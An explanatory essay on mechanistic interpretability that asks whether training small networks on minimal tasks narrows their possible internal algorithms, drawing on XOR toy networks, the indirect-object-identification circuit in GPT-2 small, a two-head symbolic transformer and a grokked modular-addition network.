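# Minimal tasks in mechanistic interpretability: whether a reduced objective narrows the possible internal solutions

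## What a minimal task is, and why it might narrow the possible solutions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define its aim as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often compare this to reverse engineering software, where a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is limited because a person wrote the software's source code, while a network's algorithm is produced by a training procedure that people designed.

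In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast mechanistic interpretability with behavioural study, which records a model's answers on a finite set of test inputs and treats the computation between input and answer as a black box. Behavioural study can show that a network adds numbers correctly but not how it does so, since two networks with identical answers may reach them by different steps.

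Minimal tasks are one response to this difficulty. A minimal task is a training objective reduced to one fully specified computation, such as adding two numbers or picking the name that a sentence has not repeated, with everything else removed from the data. A small network trained from scratch on such a task is a toy model. A pretrained model has instead learned from broad data, usually by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and the studied task is one of many it performs. Researchers who build toy models hope that such a restricted task leaves the network few possible solutions, and that they can then find out which one it learned.

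### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A standard choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without a function like the ReLU, the stacked layers could be replaced by a single layer, because a chain of weighted sums amounts to a single weighted sum. Activations are the values inside the network while it runs on a particular input. Weights stay the same for all inputs once training ends. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed.

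Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding table. From then on each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

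*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own.

MLPs work on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head adds the following vector to the stream:

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the stream at position j, and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The query-key (QK) part of the head determines these shares. It computes a query vector W_Q x_i for position i and a key vector W_K x_j for each position j up to and including i, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Given these shares, the output-value (OV) part, which is the product W_O W_V, determines what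 the head copies from each position.

In a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, a researcher can write each of the two parts of a head as a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of eight tokens gives a table of 64 entries, which a person can read in full, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives one of 2.5 billion entries.

At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit splits into one contribution per component, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference between the logits of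 the right and the wrong answer, because a component that raises both equally does not affect the difference.

Researchers also intervene in a running network through ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what the network can no longer do. They can set the component's activation to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or its value on another input. The choice affects the result. The component may never take the value zero in normal use, so the network may fail because the value is unusual and not because it needed the component. Averages can have the same flaw. If the normal activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, away from all of them.

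A researcher can also copy activations between two inputs in either direction. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". Replacing one attention head's activation in that sentence with its activation from "The capital city of Italy is" tests whether the model needs that head to produce "Paris". Copying the head's activation from the France sentence into the Italy sentence tests how far that head alone can move the model's output towards "Paris".

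An interchange intervention uses such copying to test a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses an intermediate step of the algorithm and the place in the network that is supposed to hold its value. She runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the activation at that place into a run on another input, the base. The predicted output is the algorithm's answer on the base when that one step takes its value from the source. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) score a proposal by the share of all base and source pairs for which the network's output matches this prediction.

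### One behaviour, several algorithms

XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. The formulas "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both compute XOR, but they use different intermediate steps.

| a | b | a or b | not both | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
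| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very small network can carry out either formula. Take two inputs, two ReLU neurons in the middle, h₁ and h₂, and an output that counts as 1 when it exceeds one half. These two settings of the weights both compute XOR:

- the counting network: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
- the difference network: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

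In the counting network, h₁ is above zero when a or b holds, and h₂ is above zero only when both do. The output subtracts the "both" case, as in the first formula. The difference network follows the second formula, with one neuron for each of the two ways the inputs can differ.

An interchange intervention can distinguish these networks even though they give the same answer on every input. Both output 0 on the base input (1, 1). In the counting network, replacing h₂ with its value from either (0, 1) or (1, 0) changes the answer to 1. In the difference network, neither neuron has this effect with both source inputs. Replacing h₁ changes the answer only when the value comes from (1, 0), and replacing h₂ changes it only when the value comes from (0, 1).

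### What researchers strip away

The practice of starting with small transformers goes back to Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. In December 2021 they wrote that, because modern language models are so large and complex, they had found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because attention heads raised problems that had not come up in earlier work on image models, and partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs. They called the omission a major weakness.

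Neel Nanda, the paper's second author, later made a general case for analysing toy language models (very small transformers trained in the same way as large ones). He argued that people can already read a model's inputs and outputs, and that one or two layers in between leave little room for strange complexity to build up. He acknowledged that the goal is to understand large models, but gave two reasons to study small ones. First, some circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produce a behaviour) appear in both small and large models. His main example was the induction head, which continues repeated text. Second, though he was less sure of this, researchers can learn from small models which methods and concepts work. He guessed that these lessons carry over well enough to justify the effort, provided that researchers test how far they do.

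That guess matters because, as Rai and colleagues point out, researchers will have to interpret each model and each task separately if circuits do not recur across models. Nanda argued that small models are easier to read, but his argument does not require that a small model could have learned only one algorithm. The further claim that small models leave fewer possible solutions comes from the work on minimal tasks.

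That work removes more than layers. Researchers can simplify the task so that training rewards only one computation. They can simplify the input by replacing language with a handful of symbols. They can also simplify the architecture by using fewer layers, heads or neurons, or by leaving out a whole type of component. Elhage and colleagues simplified only the architecture, and their models still had to predict the next token of ordinary text.

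Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, stripped all three at once. The task comes from research on a pretrained model, GPT-2 small, which can tell which of two names in a sentence should come next. Adhikari trained transformers on that choice alone. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator, with no verb or grammar. The model then has to produce the name that occurred only once. Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so the whole task consists of 60 sequences, all of which were in every training batch. The transformers had no MLPs, no layer normalisation and at most two attention heads in total.

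If the small transformer turns out to have a simpler mechanism than GPT-2 small, the cause will be hard to identify because everything changed at once. The mechanism may be simpler because the model had no other text to predict, because names no longer appear in varied sentences, or because two heads cannot support anything more elaborate. Separating these explanations would require intermediate cases, such as a two-head transformer trained on English sentences or a large transformer trained on the 60 sequences.

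Stripping the input also makes explanations easier to test, whether or not it simplifies the mechanism. When a task has only 60 possible inputs, a researcher can run the network on all of them and check an explanation against every one.

### The argument in four premises

Adhikari states part of the case for minimal tasks directly: circuits in large, broadly trained models may be overly complex because of the pressure of many tasks, and training on a single task can reveal more economical mechanisms. A complete argument needs more. It can run like this:

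1. A fully specified task has a known set of correct algorithms.
2. A small architecture can express only a few of them.
3. Without other objectives, no component of the network serves a second purpose.
4. Training picks among the algorithms that are left in a regular way.

If all this holds, a researcher can identify the algorithm that a toy model has learned.

The number of correct algorithms for a task depends on what counts as a step, even when someone can write out the whole task on a page. Méloux and colleagues obtain a finite list for XOR by allowing only AND, OR and negation and by capping the depth of the formula. The subtraction in the difference network is not one of those operations, although one can translate it into "a without b". A network that solved its task by a method missing from the researchers' list would count against the premise. Researchers could miss such a case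 if they test only the listed algorithms, because they may find one that fits roughly and stop there.

Capacity, meaning what an architecture of a given size can represent, does exclude some algorithms. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers between embedding and unembedding, which has access only to the current token, so at best it can reproduce how often each token follows another. In their next case, one layer of attention heads adds patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together change the probability of the next. But excluding some algorithms doesn't mean that few remain. The premise fails for a given task and size if two sets of weights, set by hand or by training, make the same architecture carry out different algorithms. The counting network and the difference network, which each have two middle neurons, are an example. So the premise isn't true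 of small architectures in general, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it for the specific architecture they are using.

The premise about second purposes concerns a known problem in pretrained models. Barez and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts and influence the model's behaviour on each of them. These neurons make it impossible to assign every component a single role. They should be less common in a model with a single objective, but a single task can have several steps, and one neuron might take part in more than one of them. If ablations and interchange interventions showed that a head or neuron in a toy model plays different roles on different inputs, that would be evidence against the premise.

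Several objectives might restrict a network more than a single objective would, since the same few neurons would have to serve them all. If researchers added tasks and found that fewer solutions or explanations remained, that would overturn the reasoning that a minimal task narrows the solutions. Simplifying the task would then be a mistake for anyone who wants a unique answer.

Training could favour the same algorithm every time, even where the architecture allows several. For example, weight decay, a common setting that Adhikari also uses, keeps shrinking the weights and so works against solutions that need large ones. The natural test is to train many networks on one task, changing only the seed, and compare what they learned.

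Such a comparison depends on what counts as a difference. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the computation. Elhage and colleagues note that one can likewise rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore describe a solution, the particular way in which a network performs its task, at the level of weights, activations or algorithm. Solution degeneracy is the degree to which independently trained networks differ internally when they perform the task equally well. It may be high in the weights and low in the algorithms. The premise is in doubt only if different seeds lead to different algorithms. If the algorithm were stable across seeds but changed with the amount of weight decay, a weaker form of the premise would still hold, because training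 with a given recipe would consistently produce the same algorithm.

### Many networks and many explanations

The four premises mainly concern which network training produces, while the conclusion concerns which explanation of a network a researcher may accept. For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation states what algorithm the network carries out and where in the network its steps take place. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only candidate that meets the chosen standard of evidence for a given network. They count two explanations as rivals when both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. An outline and a more detailed account of the same mechanism are not rivals.

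Researchers find out how many different networks solve a task by training many of them. To find out how many explanations fit one network, they have to hold that network fixed and test every candidate explanation against it. The two counts can differ. Training could produce the same network from every seed while several rival explanations fit it, or it could produce a different network each time, each with a single explanation.

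A small change to the counting network shows how the first of these can happen. If we add a third neuron h₃ that computes the same thing as h₂, and make the output h₁ − h₂ − h₃, the network still computes XOR. The "not both" step could now be assigned to h₂, to h₃, or to the two together. With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs of base and source, and each of these three candidates passes the interchange test on all 16. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the pair, even though the equation for the output makes it look like the natural answer. Méloux and colleagues search trained XOR networks systematically for competing answers of this kind, and they point out that papers in the field commonly refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there could be only one.

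How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Setting either h₂ or h₃ to zero disables the "not both" step, so the network wrongly answers 1 on the input (1, 1). That is enough for someone who only wants to disable the step, but someone who wants to know where the network computes it still has three possible answers.

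## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and in a two-head transformer

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions the subject twice and the indirect object once, so a model can find the answer by ruling out the repeated name. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

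Adhikari's toy transformers, trained only on a symbolic version of this task, offer a mechanism to compare with the one in GPT-2 small.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. For each head, they reran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. A large fall in the logit difference meant that this contribution mattered. They then used the same method to find the earlier heads that fed into these. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, shown here for the example sentence.

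| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | record which word came before |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | mark the name as repeated, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | the last word | the second "John" | steer later heads away from "John" |
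| Name mover heads | the last word | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | the last word | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | the last word | varies | take over if the name movers fail |

The four S-inhibition heads influence the choice between the names by writing into the queries of the three name movers, which makes the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser degree, the name itself. The name movers then copy whatever they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. GPT-2 small therefore selects the answer by changing where a later head attends, which takes several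 layers.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then measured the gap between the two logit differences. The gap was small when they chose heads at random, but it reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, when they searched for the heads that widened it most. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The eight backup heads are an example, since knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

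The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

### How later work has revised it

The 87% figure depends on how the circuit was tested as well as on the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. They found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can shift such scores considerably. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that an automatic search found circuits that had fewer connections than the manual one and a gap to the full model that was 84–85% smaller. The manual circuit was therefore neither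 the only candidate nor the closest fit, though a better score does not make a circuit easier to understand.

A circuit can also score well for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design difficult inputs, in which a middle sentence also repeats the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"). GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time on these inputs, compared with 0.7% normally. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit does better than the full model on inputs with a repeated indirect object, because it lacks the paths that start from the extra mention and so detects only the repetition of the subject. A new search on these inputs recovered every component of the original circuit, along with additional paths from the extra mention.

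A model may not use a single circuit for indirect object identification. The indirect object can come first in the sentence (ABBA) or second (BABA). In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence by looking for the upstream contributions that each head needs in order to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one per name order, and one of the name movers receives markedly different signals in the two. In BABA sentences, earlier heads tag the answer as the second item of a pair. This cannot work in ABBA sentences, where the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits clustered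 by wording instead.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a similar split by a different method in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They built variants of the task, searched for a circuit on each, and tested it on the others. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous evidence of a split, since one mechanism may contain the other. But they also mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset and obtained a single circuit that scored well on both. The 26 heads could likewise be a blend of mechanisms that GPT-2 small uses on different sentences.

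### One head fails and two succeed

Apart from the start marker and the separator, each of Adhikari's sequences consists of three names. The correct completion is "Mary" for "John Mary John" (the BABA order) and "John" for "John Mary Mary" (the ABBA order). Six names and two markers make a vocabulary of eight tokens, and the residual stream also has eight dimensions. A single head uses all eight dimensions, while two heads in one layer use four each, so the second head adds no parameters.

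The one-head model gave each of the two names in the sequence about half the probability. The separator token attended almost evenly to all tokens, and the head's OV circuit raised the score of every name the head attended to.

A single head cannot solve the task if its attention depends only on position and it changes each name's score in proportion to the attention that name gets. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of attention on the three names. If attention raises scores, "Mary" wins in "John Mary John" only if a₂ is larger than a₁ + a₃, and "John" wins in "John Mary Mary" only if a₁ is larger than a₂ + a₃. These conditions cannot both be true. If attention lowers scores instead, the repeated name falls below the other one, but the four names that are not in the sequence score highest. The argument might not apply to a head whose attention also depends on which names appear, so it does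 not prove that one head is never enough. Adhikari's evidence is that training did not produce a one-head solution.

With two heads in the layer, accuracy was 100%. To find out what each head contributes, Adhikari compared its output at the separator with four directions: the right name, the wrong name, their sum and their difference. One head's output was closest to the sum, and the other's to the difference (right minus wrong). In Adhikari's terms, the first is additive and the second contrastive. With made-up numbers, their contributions to the logits look like this:

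| | right name | wrong name | each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| additive head | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| contrastive head | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| total | +10 | 0 | 0 |

The additive head alone would give each of the two names 49% of the probability, much like the failed one-head model. With both heads, the contributions to the wrong name cancel, and the right name gets over 99.9% of the probability.

The contrastive head in the table would already give the right name 96% by itself, which is a problem for this account. A head with eight dimensions can do everything that a head with four can, so if the contrastive head really worked like this, one head could have solved the task. Either training failed to find a solution for the one-head model, or the learned contrastive head is less clean than the one in the table. Adhikari's measurements suggest the latter, since the learned head's output also has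 a component along the right name and one along the sum. Ablating the additive head and checking which name wins would show how much the contrastive head can do alone.

How the contrastive head tells the names apart is also less clear than Adhikari's attention maps suggest. The maps, one per name order, show the head attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not a repeat, and Adhikari concludes that this head is mainly responsible for picking out the relevant tokens. But in a one-layer model, the score that an earlier name receives depends only on that name, its position and the separator. The ratio of attention between the first "John" and the first "Mary" must therefore be the same in "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary". The difference between the two maps must come from averaging over pairs of names, which can produce it if names that attract a lot of attention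 in one position also attract it in the others.

The third name is always the one to rule out, so the head does not need to look up the unrepeated name. Adhikari reports that, on average, the additive head splits its attention about evenly between the first two names, while the contrastive head gives about half to the third name and a quarter to each of the others. Suppose the additive head raises each name's score by 24 times the total attention that name receives, and the contrastive head lowers it by 24 times. In "John Mary John", the additive head adds 12 to both names, and the contrastive head subtracts 18 from "John" and 6 from "Mary". "Mary" ends at +6, "John" at −6, and absent names at 0. In "John Mary Mary", the scores of "John" and "Mary" are swapped. Heads with four dimensions cannot produce these exact scores for six names, but they can come close enough to give the right name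 the highest score.

### Eigenvalues, positions and a second layer

The eigenvalues of the OV matrices show that the network did not learn exactly this hand-made version. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without rotating it. Positive eigenvalues in an OV matrix indicate that the head copies the tokens it attends to, and negative ones indicate that it subtracts them. Adhikari divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative. The additive head scores 1, as a copying head should. The contrastive head scores 0.55, whereas a head that only subtracted would score −1. Half of the contrastive head's eigenvalues are positive, so it also does some copying. The other half are complex numbers with negative real parts, which combine subtraction with rotation.

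The QK eigenvalues are weaker evidence. The same ratio is −0.06 for the additive head and −0.65 for the contrastive head, whose largest eigenvalue is about −17.5. Adhikari interprets this as strong suppression of attention. However, training scores only the prediction at the separator, so in a one-layer model only the separator's query affects the loss. The eigenvalues summarise the whole matrix, including its effect on queries from other tokens, which the task never uses.

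The experiments on position are more informative. Adhikari replaced the six name embeddings with their average, so that only position distinguished one name from another. The additive head still attended to the first two names, and the contrastive head attended mainly to the third. We would expect this if the network subtracts the third name because of its position.

A model trained without positional embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy. It has no information about which name is third, so it has to select the name that occurs once, a task to which attention is poorly suited. If each "Mary" receives r times as much attention as each "John", the ratio of total attention on "Mary" to total attention on "John" is r to 2 when "John" is repeated and 2r to 1 when "Mary" is repeated. To favour the unrepeated name in both cases, a head would need r to be both above 2 and below one half, which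 is impossible.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and it performed about as well as the two-head model. The first layer gathers information about the earlier names at the position of the third name, and the second layer moves it from there to the separator. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, meaning that a later head uses the output of an earlier one. Adhikari tested it by subtracting the first layer's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key. A model that had only lost track of which name was repeated could still guess right half the time, so the fall to nearly zero for the query suggests that the subtraction pushed the model towards wrong answers. The result shows that the query matters, but not exactly what information it carries.

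The two-layer model learned to use composition, but Adhikari notes that its two heads could have worked independently, each writing to its own half of the residual stream, like the heads in the one-layer model. This architecture therefore allows at least two solutions, even for a task with only 60 possible inputs. The paper mentions no random seeds or repeated runs, so it does not show whether the heads would divide the work in the same way if the model were trained again.

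There is also no held-out test, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences. The accuracy is still valid because it covers every possible input, but the lack of a held-out test matters for the interpretation. The model has a few hundred weights, enough for the heads to adjust to particular names, and the averaged attention maps would hide this. Leaving some pairs of names out of training and testing on them would show whether the network learned a rule for any two names.

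### Does broad training make circuits complex?

If Adhikari is right about "multi-task pressures", GPT-2 small needs 26 heads for a task that two can do because the same heads must also help predict every other kind of text. The comparison is consistent with this explanation, but other differences between the models could explain the difference in head count.

One is the data. The symbolic task always puts the name to rule out in the same place, whereas names in an English sentence can appear almost anywhere, with other words between them, so GPT-2 small first has to find the names and work out which one is repeated. Much of its circuit does this. The duplicate token, induction, previous token and S-inhibition heads all help to detect the repetition or pass that information on. A model that did only this task on English sentences might need these heads too. Adhikari acknowledges not having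 tested how much structural complexity the two-head circuit can handle.

The two models also differ in size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it has room for heads that duplicate each other's work. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so favors redundancy. They also speculate that the two negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The eight backup heads and two negative name movers make up over a third of the circuit, and neither explanation for them depends on the number of tasks.

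The head counts also measure different things. The toy model has two heads in total, while 26 is the number of heads that one method picked out of GPT-2 small. The traces by Franco and colleagues contain an average of 85 components for a single IOI sentence.

A better test would change only one factor. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) come close in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They continued training GPT-2 on broad web text but penalised every attention connection between tokens, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value (3.50, up from 3.48). Only 0.22% of these connections remained active. On a copying task, the number of heads needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer fell from 61 to 9. Across all the tasks and models they compared, including IOI, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times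 fewer connections.

The sparse model still had to predict all the text that the original did, so broad training alone does not force circuits to be as large as those in the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues attribute the complexity to the lack of any incentive in ordinary training to use simple algorithms. In another of their examples, a four-layer transformer with one head per layer spread its attention over nearly all positions even though it was trained only on two-digit addition. When the same model was trained with a penalty on connections, it learned a pattern that a person can follow, first looking up the digits to be added and then attending to the carry where one is needed.

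Multi-task pressure could still contribute to complexity. The penalty applied only to attention, so some of the computation may have moved into the MLPs, which these counts don't cover. A model that can be made sparse might also have been sparse from the start if it had less to learn. Experiments that add tasks to a fixed architecture test this more directly. But the evidence so far favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which broad training is one of several things that allow complexity, and explicit pressure towards simplicity matters at least as much.

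### From the small mechanism to the large one

Adhikari's model does show that a single layer with two heads is enough for the symbolic task. Choosing between two names therefore does not in itself require duplicate detection, inhibition and a chain of heads. One trained network is sufficient evidence for this, despite the missing seeds and the impure contrastive head.

This doesn't show that the circuit in GPT-2 small is an elaborate version of the same mechanism. To show it, researchers would have to find parts of GPT-2 small that play the additive and contrastive roles, and use interchange interventions to confirm that they behave as the small mechanism predicts. The known circuit has no obvious candidates. The contrastive head directly lowers the wrong name's score in the output, whereas the S-inhibition heads mainly redirect the attention of the name movers. The negative name movers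 do lower a name's score directly, but it is usually the right name. The two-layer model is somewhat closer to GPT-2 small because it also gathers information at the repeated name and reads it from there at the end of the prompt, though Adhikari did not compare the two models head by head.

The two mechanisms would also behave differently on the input with the extra sentence about Mary. A network that subtracted the subject of the last clause would still answer correctly, because "John" is still the name to rule out. GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes on such inputs, as one would expect of a model that detects repeated names, because both names are now repeated.

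## How one network adds modulo a prime

Adhikari's two-head transformer solves its task perfectly, but several steps of its mechanism are still guesses. Researchers have come much closer to a full account of another small transformer, which adds two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. If the ordinary sum is p or more, one subtracts p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

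Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The network has one layer, with four attention heads of 32 dimensions each and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and it has no layer normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing. They used weight decay and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

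Every number is a separate token with a random starting vector, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, or that the tokens stand for numbers. The network has to learn this from the answers to the training pairs.

### Grokking

The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but kept failing on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

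*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delayed generalisation. Its most dramatic example was division modulo 97. With half of the pairs in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other pairs improved very little in the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The delay was longer with less data. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data from a training set already near the smallest workable size increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

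Grokking does not show which algorithm a model has learned. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) induced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to examine the addition network's internals to learn what it does after it groks.

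### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding b to a means rotating from a by b's angle. Sums of p or more wrap around correctly because a full turn leads back to the start. Consecutive numbers can also be further apart, so that counting from 0 to p takes k turns instead of one. This k is the frequency, and the angle of a is w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p.

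Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds in this way, at several frequencies at once:

1. The embedding represents a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b likewise, for a few frequencies k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum. With x for the angle w_k a and y for the angle w_k b, the identities are:
   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
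3. The output weights contain cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding gives
   cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. Here is the calculation for p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with equal weights on frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

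| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would repeat these columns, so there are three distinct frequencies for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

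A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but the margin is tiny when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Another frequency gives the same margin but makes different wrong answers the closest. At k = 14, they are 8 away from the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost exactly one turn. Training rewards a large gap between the logits. To put the right answer's logit 10 above the closest wrong ones, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes such large weights.

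Several frequencies together do much better because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ between frequencies. At a distance of 8, frequency 35 scores −0.99, which offsets the 0.998 from frequency 14. At a distance of 16, both score above 0.96, but frequency 52 scores −0.65. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed mainly uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6, so scaling each wave up about four times gives the same gap of 10.

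### Evidence from the trained network

The first clue was periodic structure. Any list of 113 numbers equals a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates the size of each term. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding table, they found only six significant frequencies, five of which later parts of the network used significantly. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as a and b changed. In the logits, only 20 of more than 12,000 possible components were significant.

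Correct answers do not require so few frequencies. A perfect lookup table, which assigns 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other, contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts.

The weights also match the formula. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix shows how strongly each neuron affects each answer. If the network uses this algorithm, the product should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The part of the matrix not captured by these patterns was less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern takes a weighted sum of the neurons, which should be proportional to cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)). These two functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the sums. The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires its two terms to have coefficients of the same size, and for the cosine at frequency 14, the measured sum was mostly 44.6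 cos(w a) cos(w b) − 43.6 sin(w a) sin(w b).

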